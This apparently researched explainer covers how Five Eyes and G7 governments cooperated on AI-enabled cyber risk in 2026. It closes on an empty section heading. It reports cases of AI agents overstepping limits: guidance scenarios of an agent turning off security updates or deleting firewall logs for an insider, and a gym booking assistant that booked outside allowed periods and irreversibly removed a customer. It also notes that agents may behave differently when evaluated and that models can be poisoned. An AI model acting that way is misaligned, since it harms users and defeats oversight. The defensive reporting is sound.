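# Allied governments and AI-enabled cyber risk: what they do together and why cyber came first

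## What is AI-enabled cyber risk, and which government bodies deal with it?

AI-enabled cyber risk is the added risk to computer systems when artificial intelligence finds weaknesses, writes attack code or carries out intrusions. Since 2023, and especially in 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom and their allies have worked together on this risk. Their main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Two kinds of government body handle most of this work. Cyber security agencies track attackers and advise targeted organisations, and AI institutes test the models.

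Criminals and states broke into computers long before AI could help them, so it is hard to measure what AI adds. In November 2026 an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools had enabled the attack, although the authorities did not yet know who was behind it. In the official account, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he pointed to the speed and nature of the attack while the investigation was still open. He also said that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That count depends on how officials decide that AI assisted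 an attack, and an intrusion rarely leaves clear proof either way.

### From vulnerability to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to, such as read another customer's records or run programs on a company's server. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a wider definition that includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. To do harm with a flaw, an attacker has to write code that uses it, called an exploit. Turning a known flaw into a reliable exploit can take weeks of skilled work.

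According to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, people find vulnerabilities in ways that range from targeted testing to noticing something out of place during ordinary use. A well-meaning finder tells the vendor privately. The vendor then writes a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, and usually publishes it with a description of the flaw. Customers learn from this disclosure that they need to act, but it also shows attackers where to look.

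A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when attackers learn of it. Definitions vary, which affects any statistic about zero-days. NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* covers attacks on previously unknown flaws. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* distinguishes a flaw that becomes public before its vendor knows of it from one that becomes public before a fix is available, whether or not the vendor knew. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* calls a zero-day an "n-day" once it is public. AI could help with discovering new flaws, which requires searching unfamiliar code, and with attacking n-days, which requires turning a published description into a working exploit before customers install the patch.

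The time between discovering a software flaw and repairing it has several parts. The software company Red Hat uses "vulnerability window" for the period from a flaw's publication until a fix or workaround is available. Customers remain at risk for longer, until the patch is running on their own machines.

An illustrative example shows why the attackers' speed counts for so much. Suppose that a vendor discloses a flaw and releases the patch on the same day, and that an organisation installs the patch 30 days later. If attackers need 20 days to build a working attack, the organisation is exposed for 10 days. If they need 2 days, it is exposed for 28. In general,

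exposure = max(0, P − A)

where P is the number of days from disclosure to patching and A is the number of days from disclosure to a working attack. The organisation did nothing differently in the two cases, yet its exposure almost tripled. To get back to 10 days it would have to patch within 12 days instead of 30. That is hard for a hospital or a power company, whose engineers test each update before they install it because a faulty update can also stop the service.

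Faster patching cannot remove all of the exposure if the attack comes before the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days. With A at −7, the organisation in the example would be exposed for 37 days, the first seven with no patch to install. However, the estimate covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, and a small number of zero-days used long before a fix appeared can make the mean negative.

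Most flaws are never exploited. In its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the security company Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities (those scoring 7 or more on the standard ten-point severity scale) with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 and 7 in 2022. Even after that rise, the exploited flaws equalled only 0.8% of disclosures, so part of a defender's problem is choosing which patches to install first. Rapid7 attributes the faster pace to automation, AI and the industrialisation of cybercrime together, so its figures don't measure AI's share separately. Both companies also sell security services, which is a reason to read their warnings with some care.

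### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

Attackers and defenders both start by reading code or probing a system to find flaws and confirm that they are real. An AI model that does this well can help either. In July 2026, engineers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used frontier models to search their own research platform for misconfigurations, according to an AISI case study. An intruder with access to the same platform and models could have begun with much the same search.

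Once a flaw is discovered, an attacker needs one exploit and one machine that still has the flaw, while the defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and get it onto every affected machine, many of which belong to other people. This is why CERT/CC's goals for vulnerability response include limiting attackers' advantage and reducing the number of vulnerable installations as quickly as possible. AI that speeds up only discovery would help attackers more than defenders, at least until repair speeds up too.

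Defenders have advantages of their own. A vendor has its own source code and can search it for flaws before release, when a fix costs little and no customer is at risk. Defenders can also benefit if a developer lets them use a powerful model before attackers can get anything comparable. Whether AI favours attack or defence therefore depends partly on who receives a model first, which governments can influence.

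### The Five Eyes and the G7

The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of British and American cooperation on intercepted communications during and after the Second World War, and its members routinely exchange secret material. The G7 is a forum of large advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. G7 leaders and ministers meet under a presidency that rotates among the members each year. They can make political commitments, but the G7 has no power to enforce them.

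Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to both the G7 and the Five Eyes. Australia and New Zealand are in the Five Eyes but not the G7, and France, Germany, Italy and Japan are in the G7 but not the Five Eyes.

### What the cyber security agencies see and do

Leaders of six agencies signed the call to action of June 2026 that appears as NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026).

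| Country | Cyber security agency | Parent body |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre | Government Communications Security Bureau |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) |
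| United States | National Security Agency (NSA), through its cybersecurity directorate | Department of Defense |
| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security |

Every agency in the table except CISA is a signals intelligence service or part of one. These services intercept foreign communications, so their cyber centres can see activity by hostile hacking groups that a civilian regulator could not. The dual use of cyber skills also arises within a single organisation, since its intelligence staff may want to exploit a flaw abroad that its defensive staff want fixed at home. CISA is a civilian agency that protects the networks of US federal civilian departments, which it can order to install patches. It also works with the companies that run critical infrastructure such as power and water.

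The agencies learn from intelligence and victims' reports who is attacking whom, and how. They publish guidance, warn organisations at risk and help them recover. They also write threat assessments, which are judgements about who can attack, how, and how likely it is. One such judgement is the British NCSC's warning, reported by The Straits Times in November 2026, that the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years. In a statement to Parliament, British ministers described the NCSC as the "national technical authority for cyber security, including AI".

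Even an agency that knows a lot about attackers needs access to an AI model to understand it before any attacker has used it. Some agencies have begun to get that access. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre is using frontier models and working with their providers so that it can advise the country's organisations, according to its *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). It also works with vendors that have been testing the models.

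### What the AI institutes see and do

AI institutes assess the same risk by testing AI models. Their staff give a model tasks under controlled conditions, often before its public release, and measure what it can do. They also study subjects other than cyber attack.

Britain's institute, AISI, exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. Its researchers study questions including how far AI can help with cyber attacks, how well developers' safeguards hold, and whether people can keep control of AI systems. It informs allied governments as well as its own. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the government broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026)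 announced the change on 22 July 2026. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet.

The US institute is smaller and has changed its name twice. According to NIST, its parent body, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains the more familiar name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models and represents US interests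 abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome, so it takes part in disputes over AI rules as well as doing technical work.

CAISI can get extensive access to AI models. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers need such versions to measure capability, because a model's refusal of a harmful request is little evidence of whether it could have carried it out.

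Neither institute licenses models. AISI's tests are not safety certificates, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material, according to its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. CAISI relies on agreements that developers are free to refuse. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By November 2026, according to the same report, CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared political influence over the findings, while others thought the move could bring the institute more prominence and money.

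In Washington, the division between the two kinds of body has become less clear. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that brings CAISI's testers together with the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. An executive order of June 2026 went further by giving the NSA a central part in testing. Under the order, national security officials build a classified benchmark for cyber capability, and the NSA's director decides which models cross its threshold, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to selected partners. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework but did not disclose the document or its metrics, Wang reported in *White House finalizes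 voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly where the NSA's testing ends and CAISI's begins.

### Four kinds of cooperation

When governments say they are cooperating on AI and cyber security, they may mean any of four activities with very different requirements.

Joint guidance is advice that agencies in several countries publish together, as the Five Eyes agencies did in June 2026. The agencies have to agree on a text but do not have to share secrets, and the organisations that read the guidance are usually not required to follow it.

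In shared assessment, governments pool their judgements about what models or attackers can do. They may exchange threat assessments or carry out joint testing, in which several institutes run agreed tests and compare results. The institutes' main forum began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now has the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST announced that the network's members have published a list of key practices and open questions about measurement. The institutes need common methods because if two of them test the same model with different tools, their scores may not be comparable.

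Shared access to models means that one government helps another test or use a model it could not otherwise reach. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share model access, test models jointly and exchange staff, according to AISI. The developer usually has to consent because it holds the model, unless the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters. In November 2026, Burnham offered to open AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries. This is easier to give than model access, because a government can lend its testers without having the right to pass on a company's model.

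Governments respond jointly to incidents while an attack is under way or just after it ends. They exchange technical traces of the intruder, warn other likely victims, and sometimes disable the attacker's servers or name the state responsible. They may have only hours to act, and the victim's government has to reveal weaknesses it would rather keep quiet. The Five Eyes agencies have long experience of joint response to ordinary cyber attacks, whereas the AI institutes exist mainly for testing and research.

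No single treaty or organisation covers all four activities. Allied governments work together on AI-enabled cyber risk through overlapping groups, mainly the Five Eyes, the G7 and the International Network, and through agreements between pairs of governments. What one group agrees or publishes does not commit governments outside it. New Zealand, for example, belongs to the Five Eyes but not the G7, so a commitment by G7 ministers places no duty on it.

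## What have the Five Eyes governments done together?

The Five Eyes countries issued three main joint texts on AI and cyber security in 2026. Their cyber agencies published guidance on AI agents in May and a call to action for business leaders in June, and their security ministers agreed a communiqué in August. These texts built on earlier cooperation, including guidelines for secure AI development in 2023. Companies are not legally required to follow any of them. Individual governments issued the binding rules, including a three-day repair deadline that the United States set twelve days before the call to action.

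### The May guidance on AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools, without a person directing each step. A company might use one to answer customers, approve payments or install patches. On 1 May 2026, the six agencies that later signed the June statement published advice on using agents safely, titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring described it in a note to clients, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), as the first Five Eyes cyber security guidance specifically about agents.

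The guidance deals mainly with AI that an organisation itself installs, rather than AI that attackers use. An organisation that deploys an agent gives software the power to act on its systems, and an attacker who tricks or takes over the agent gets the same power. The agencies sort the risks into five groups.

| Risk group | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to it can change contracts and approve payments. |
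| Design and configuration | A customer support agent relies on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker who takes over one component can use those old permissions to reach account functions. |
| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. |
| Structure | One agent produces a false output, other agents accept it as true, and the error spreads through the whole system. |
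| Accountability | Several agents share a decision about a payment, and scattered logs hide which of them caused a mistake. |

Another of the agencies' scenarios shows how an agent meant to improve security can weaken it. A company lets an agent install patches and gives it write access across its file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the insider is not one of the IT staff with that authority. Investigators then lack the records they would need to trace an intrusion.

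The agencies' remedies for this kind of failure are mostly ordinary security measures. They advise operators to give each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires, keep agents from writing to logs, and hold any request to delete records until a person approves it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs human approval. The agencies also advise organisations to start with limited access and expand it only as they learn how the agent behaves.

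Overall, the agencies recommend that organisations use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. One reason is that testing is still weak. The agencies write that small changes in wording can change the result of a security evaluation, that results vary by scenario, and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. They conclude that these gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Agents may also behave differently during evaluations.

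The scenarios in the guidance are hypothetical, but a small real case followed in August. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News, reported that an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The directorate used the incident to illustrate the behaviour risks in the guidance, because the assistant had completed its task in a way the user had not approved. The incident did little harm, but an agent with access to hospital appointments or company payments could take the same kind of shortcut.

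### The call to action of 22 June

The June text, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), is three pages long and has the subtitle "why leaders must act now". Six people signed it:

- Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre
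- Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre
- Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA
- David Imbordino, director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate

The heads of the five countries' cyber agencies signed the warning, but press accounts were vaguer about its source. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) attributed it to officials of the five countries, and others to the intelligence alliance as a whole. No minister or Five Eyes oversight body signed it. The warning therefore carries the authority of people who see attacks firsthand, but it does not commit their governments to new laws or spending.

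The agencies expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. Their most widely reported claim is "The timeline is not years, it is months." They do not specify what will happen in that time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, took the phrase to mean the time until the public release of AI that could greatly strengthen cyber attacks, but the agencies did not write that. They also write that adversaries already use AI to move faster, so part of the threat they describe is already present.

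The agencies use "months" again near the end of the statement to describe how quickly assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date. This meaning is more useful to an executive, because a company that reviews its cyber risks once a year could spend much of that year relying on outdated assumptions. The claim is hard to check as a forecast because the agencies published no test results, incident counts or probabilities with it. The British NCSC's later warning about an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years is easier to check because it specifies an event and a period.

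The agencies then list five practical actions:

1. Reduce the attack surface, which means limiting access and outside connections, and isolating systems that do not need to be reachable.
2. Speed up patching, especially for operational systems with long update cycles.
3. Deal with legacy systems that no longer have support from their vendors.
4. Strengthen identity and access controls, with strong authentication and regular reviews of who can reach critical systems.
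5. Prepare for incidents by testing response plans and training teams, on the assumption that breaches will occur.

The measures other than patching help when a patch comes too late or never comes. Vendors may never fix newly discovered flaws in products they no longer support, so customers who keep those products connected stay exposed. An attacker cannot directly reach a system that has no outside connection, however quickly an AI model can write an exploit for it. Access controls and rehearsed response plans limit the damage once an intruder is inside. If attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists, as Google Cloud's estimate suggests, these measures matter at least as much as patching quickly.

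The statement is for boards and executives, as Cybersecurity Dive also reported. The agencies call cyber risk a core business risk and ask leaders to give their security staff authority and resources. They also want leaders to be confident that security controls will work in a real incident, not only on paper. The agencies mention vendors briefly in the closing appeal, and want secure-by-design products, which have security built in from the start, to become standard.

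The agencies give no separate instructions to AI developers, and do not ask them to test models before release, delay a release or restrict who can use a model. They assume more capable models are coming and concentrate on preparing the organisations that attackers will target. That fits the ordinary work of a cyber agency, but it leaves other parts of government to deal with the models that create the added risk.

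The agencies also urge organisations to use AI for defence, to find vulnerabilities earlier, monitor unusual behaviour and respond faster. This is hard to combine with the May advice to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A tool that reads a company's code and reports possible flaws to an engineer can follow both pieces of advice. An agent that disconnects servers on its own during an attack would respond quickly, but a wrong decision could stop the company's services. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended measures for using agents in cyber defence, such as live monitoring, logs and ways to interrupt an agent, and referred organisations back to the May guidance. Companies still have to decide how much speed to give up for human approval.

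### The ministers' meeting in Sydney

Home affairs, interior and security ministers of the five countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. Most of their communiqué (Five Country Ministerial, 2026) concerns hostile states, terrorism, security at major events and organised crime. Several of these sections mention AI. The ministers write, for example, that terrorists can use it for propaganda and attack planning, and that AI-enabled technology has contributed to the rapid growth of scam centres.

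The ministers' main commitment on models, made in a short section on AI and national security, was to collaborate more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", in order to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security. The June statement contains nothing comparable. Access was already contentious because a US order in June had barred non-Americans from Anthropic's most advanced models. The ministers did not specify who should get access, how soon, or what a developer would have to do.

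The ministers went less far on oversight of AI models. They "discussed" the characteristics of a model that may require additional government scrutiny, but did not adopt any criteria, such as a score on a cyber test above which all five governments would examine a model. Each government can still decide for itself which models to examine.

The ministers also shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis to find out who would do what. These exercises can reveal simple problems, such as two departments each expecting the other to call the AI developer. Each country had run its own exercises, and the ministers did not rehearse a response together. The communiqué does not include the lessons, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the exchange was.

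### What changed in national practice

The clearest change in binding rules came on 10 June 2026, when CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 for US government networks. It combines and updates two older directives on repairing vulnerabilities. CISA cited AI as one reason for the directive, writing that AI may further narrow the time between the release of a patch and attackers exploiting the flaw it fixes. The directive was not a result of the allied statement that CISA joined in June, because the statement came later that month.

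The directive requires federal civilian agencies to sort vulnerabilities by risk instead of treating them all as equally urgent. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* lists four criteria:

- whether the vulnerable system is exposed to the public internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have actually used
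- whether an attacker can automate the exploit
- how much control the exploit gives the attacker

According to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*, agencies have three calendar days in the highest-risk cases to fix the vulnerable software or equipment, disable it or take it off the internet. They can address lower-risk flaws later.

In the previous section's example, where attackers needed 2 days to build a working attack, patching within 3 days instead of 30 would cut the exposure from 28 days to 1. If attackers had begun 7 days before disclosure, the exposure would still last 10 days, most of them before a patch existed. This makes another part of the directive important. In designated scenarios, agencies must check whether an intruder compromised the system before they patched it. Otherwise they might fix the flaw while the intruder still has access.

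Agencies can meet such a deadline only if few flaws fall under it. CyberScoop reported that when CISA examined one large agency, just 1% of its vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. That agency may not be typical, but its figures show how CISA can demand faster patching without asking staff to patch everything at once. The approach depends on sorting flaws correctly. If AI lets attackers use flaws they previously ignored, some of that 60% could become urgent before the next upgrade.

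The directive covers only federal civilian agencies, but related rules reach some private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, responded six days later. It made matching rules on detecting, evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December 2026. Cloud companies that want to keep government customers therefore have a commercial reason to comply. CISA recommends the same risk-based approach to other organisations, but cannot use this directive to require it.

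Other members took their own steps. The Australian Signals Directorate updated its Information Security Manual before the June statement, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. Australian government agencies must follow the manual, whose principles include making systems secure by design and by default. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents. It is also working with the agencies that run the government's digital programme so that they consider cyber security when planning and buying systems rather than after installing them.

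The American and Australian changes both came before the joint statement. This timing suggests that the agencies used the statement to tell business leaders about a concern that some of the agencies had already acted on at home. The statement may still have helped, since a company that operates in several of the countries gets the same message from each. There is no public evidence yet of how many companies changed their plans because of it.

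### Old advice with no power to compel

Critics often say the June statement contains little new advice. Information Age's *Call to action* described most of the practical actions as known cybersecurity basics. When the magazine asked the Australian Signals Directorate how companies should approach AI adoption, a spokesperson directed it to existing advice. An executive with a competent security team would have learned little about what to do.

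The agencies concede this in their statement: "These actions are not new, but are now urgent". They reason that faster attacks make it riskier to put off familiar work. A commentary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks* supports the agencies' priorities. It acknowledges much hype about AI and cyber security, but advises defenders to assume that adversaries have AI as good as their own. If so, defenders cannot count on better AI for a lasting advantage, and basic protections become more important.

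This is a good answer to the complaint that the advice is old, but it explains less convincingly why organisations will now follow it. CyberScoop reported that CISA officials cited Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair had risen to 43 days. Because attackers were known to use these flaws, most of the organisations concerned had a strong reason to act, yet they had still not finished. Some may lack staff, and others may run equipment that is hard to stop for an update. Telling their boards that the matter is urgent helps if it brings more money and people.

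Crowe was more optimistic. In a statement that iTnews quoted, she said that the tools and capabilities for defence already exist, and that organisations would be in a good position if they reviewed their risk plans and acted on them. The Verizon figures suggest that acting on the plans is harder than reviewing them.

The statement also gives executives no measurable target. It has no repair deadline and no order of priority among the five actions, whereas CISA's directive specifies which flaws a federal agency must fix in three days and which can wait. Precise deadlines would be hard to set for every business in five countries, since a bank and a power station cannot patch at the same pace. But without them, a board can claim to have "accelerated" patching after a very small improvement.

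Voluntary guidance can still gain some force over time. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients that compliance expectations around AI agents would grow, and advised them to keep records of how they had reduced the risks. After a breach, a company that had ignored advice from all five governments could find it harder to defend its choices to a regulator, an insurer or a court. For now, this is a forecast by lawyers, and the agencies state in the May guidance that it is general material, not legal advice.

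### Cooperation since September 2026

The five countries appear to have issued no new joint text on AI and cyber risk between the Sydney communiqué and early December. Some members continued the work in smaller groups. In October, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security, citing the June call to action as background. They agreed to share information better and to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The two governments can therefore pass on AI findings securely without building a new channel.

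A more urgent case arose in December, this time involving encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged those responsible for the most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, which should withstand attacks from both conventional computers and the more powerful quantum computers that engineers are trying to build.

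The NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The threat can be significant even if few systems are in immediate danger because, the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Military information that must stay secret for twenty years needs stronger protection now, even if nobody can break its encryption for another ten.

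Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster change of encryption. At least three of the five countries therefore gave similar advice at about the same time, although the joint statement that Matishak and Martin describe was solely American. Unlike the June call to action, the NSA's advice named particular systems and the kinds of encryption their operators should remove. The agency could be that specific partly because AI developers had privately told it what they had found.

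## What have the G7 and financial authorities done?

The G7 divides its work on AI and cyber risk among four groups of officials. Between October 2025 and October 2026, its financial experts, cyber agencies and digital ministers each issued texts on this risk. The texts place no legal duties on companies. In October 2026 the digital ministers considered a high-level group that would connect the four groups, but left it as an option.

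### Four groups with different members

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, listed the four groups in a footnote to an October statement. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes them using a provisional translation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

| Group | Who takes part | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Officials responsible for digital and technology policy | AI models and the companies that develop them |
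| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cyber security agencies and centres | Attackers, vulnerabilities and advice to organisations |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors | Banks, payments and markets |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign ministry officials | The conduct of other states |

The Ise-Shima group is named after the place in Japan where G7 leaders met in 2016. Under the French presidency, it belonged to the foreign affairs track and the Cyber Expert Group to the finance track. Each track is a series of meetings that leads up to one set of ministers.

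This division could cause trouble when each group of officials has information the others need. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a company that processes payments for banks in several G7 countries. The banks tell their financial supervisors that payments have stopped. Cyber agencies receive technical traces of the intrusion, while digital ministries contact the model's developer. If the evidence points to a hostile state, foreign ministries have to decide whether to accuse it.

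### What the cyber agencies published

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group met in Paris on 27 May 2026. ANSSI (2026), the French cyber security agency that hosted the meeting, attributes the resulting declaration to the G7 members' national agencies and centres. Like the Five Eyes statement 26 days later, the declaration therefore came from officials who deal with attacks, not from ministers.

In the declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes AI as both a weapon for attackers and a target. An attacker might poison a model by tampering with it or its training data so that it later behaves wrongly. A poisoned model that screens email for malicious software could let one gang's messages through. The agencies also warn that attackers may steal sensitive data from AI systems or compromise the software that developers build them from.

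The G7's most practical work on AI is a text on the minimum elements that a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain for an AI system. An SBOM lists the components of a piece of software, many of which its vendor did not write. Germany and Italy negotiated the text, and the G7 published it in mid-May. It is meant to let people identify risks and vulnerabilities quickly.

When researchers disclose a serious flaw in a software component, a hospital that uses twenty AI products from different vendors needs to know which ones contain it. Without lists of each product's components, the hospital has to ask all twenty vendors and wait for their replies. With accurate lists, it can search for the component's name, find the three products that contain it and disconnect them the same day. The lists save time between disclosure and repair, but they don't repair flaws or reveal undiscovered ones.

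The G7 agencies' other advice on AI resembles that of the Five Eyes. The G7 agencies expect attackers to automate more of their work, and recommend basic security measures and modern systems. Because AI can help find vulnerabilities, they also want organisations to patch the most critical ones first. CISA's directive took the same approach two weeks later. The Five Eyes agencies conveyed much more urgency in June, but an organisation that had followed the G7 advice would already have started on several of the same tasks.

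The G7 agencies put more responsibility on vendors. In a passage about small and medium-sized companies, they argue that governments should expect action from "the parties best able to address a risk". A dental practice with no security staff cannot examine the code of its booking system, but the company that sells the system can. If that company builds in security from the start, thousands of customers benefit without doing anything. But the agencies only state an expectation, so a vendor that sells insecure software more cheaply still has a commercial reason to continue until a law or its customers require better security.

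The group also worked on encryption. Canada negotiated a statement with practical guidance for technical managers moving medium-sized and large organisations to quantum-resistant encryption. The agencies called this move urgent about six months before the NSA's December warning, partly because attackers could later decrypt data they had already stolen, which was also one of the NSA's reasons. An organisation that started in May because of quantum computers would also have been better prepared for the December news.

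### What the finance group and the leaders did

Britain's finance ministry released the Cyber Expert Group's statement on AI on 6 October 2025, almost eight months before the cyber agencies' declaration (HM Treasury, 2025). The group considered generative AI (which produces text, code or images), AI agents and other advanced systems. It encouraged governments and financial authorities to follow developments, work with companies and universities, and deal early with new cyber risks from AI.

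Encouragement leaves each country free to choose its own response. One supervisor could question every large bank about its use of AI while another commissions a study, and both would have followed the advice. The experts did at least put AI on the agenda of finance ministries and central banks before G7 leaders took up AI's effect on financial stability in 2026.

At their summit in Évian, France, on 17 June, G7 leaders said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. This is a much wider task than preventing attacks on banks. An economist studying whether AI will replace accountants needs different evidence from an engineer studying whether it can break into a payment system. The assessors will therefore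 have to divide their time between cyber risk and economic questions.

Security experts were worried at the time about Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that could find flaws in code for attackers as well as defenders. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might restore some of the access lost under the June order, which barred non-Americans from the company's most advanced models. The order made it harder for financial authorities outside the United States to assess what the models could do to their banks, because their own experts might not be allowed to use them.

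### Why finance is especially exposed

At the summit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that the EU should be able to use the best AI models. She pointed out that Europeans and Americans use each other's technology and that "our financial systems are interconnected". Financial authorities may have acted early because of those connections, since an attack on one company can cause problems for many others.

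Shared suppliers create part of the risk. If ten banks run separate systems and each has an independent 5% chance of a serious intrusion in a given year, the chance that at least five suffer one in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten instead depend on a single supplier, and there is a 5% chance each year of an intrusion there that affects them all, that chance rises to 1 in 20, even though each bank's own risk and the expected number of affected banks (0.5 a year) stay the same.

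Real banks fall between these extremes, since they use several suppliers and can sometimes switch to a backup. But the example shows why a supervisor that checks banks one at a time could miss the greatest danger. It also needs to know which suppliers and software the banks share, and bills of materials like those of the G7 cyber agencies could help it find out.

Common software has a similar effect even when banks have different suppliers. If an AI model helps an attacker write an exploit for a widely used database, the attacker can try it on every bank that runs the database. The banks then all have to install the same patch at once, and may compete for the same outside specialists. A slower attacker would give some of them time to learn from the first victim.

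A cyberattack on one bank can also harm banks that were not attacked. If the bank cannot send payments, others go without money they were counting on that day. Customers of healthy banks may also withdraw their savings because they fear their bank will be next. A central bank can lend to a sound bank that runs short of money, but the loan doesn't restore lost data or remove an intruder.

Outside finance, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that telecommunications networks, which are complex and increasingly interdependent, also create a systemic risk. Dependence on shared technology therefore cannot fully explain why financial authorities acted early. They also had their own group of cyber experts in the G7, so they could discuss AI without first creating a new forum.

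### What the ministers declared in May

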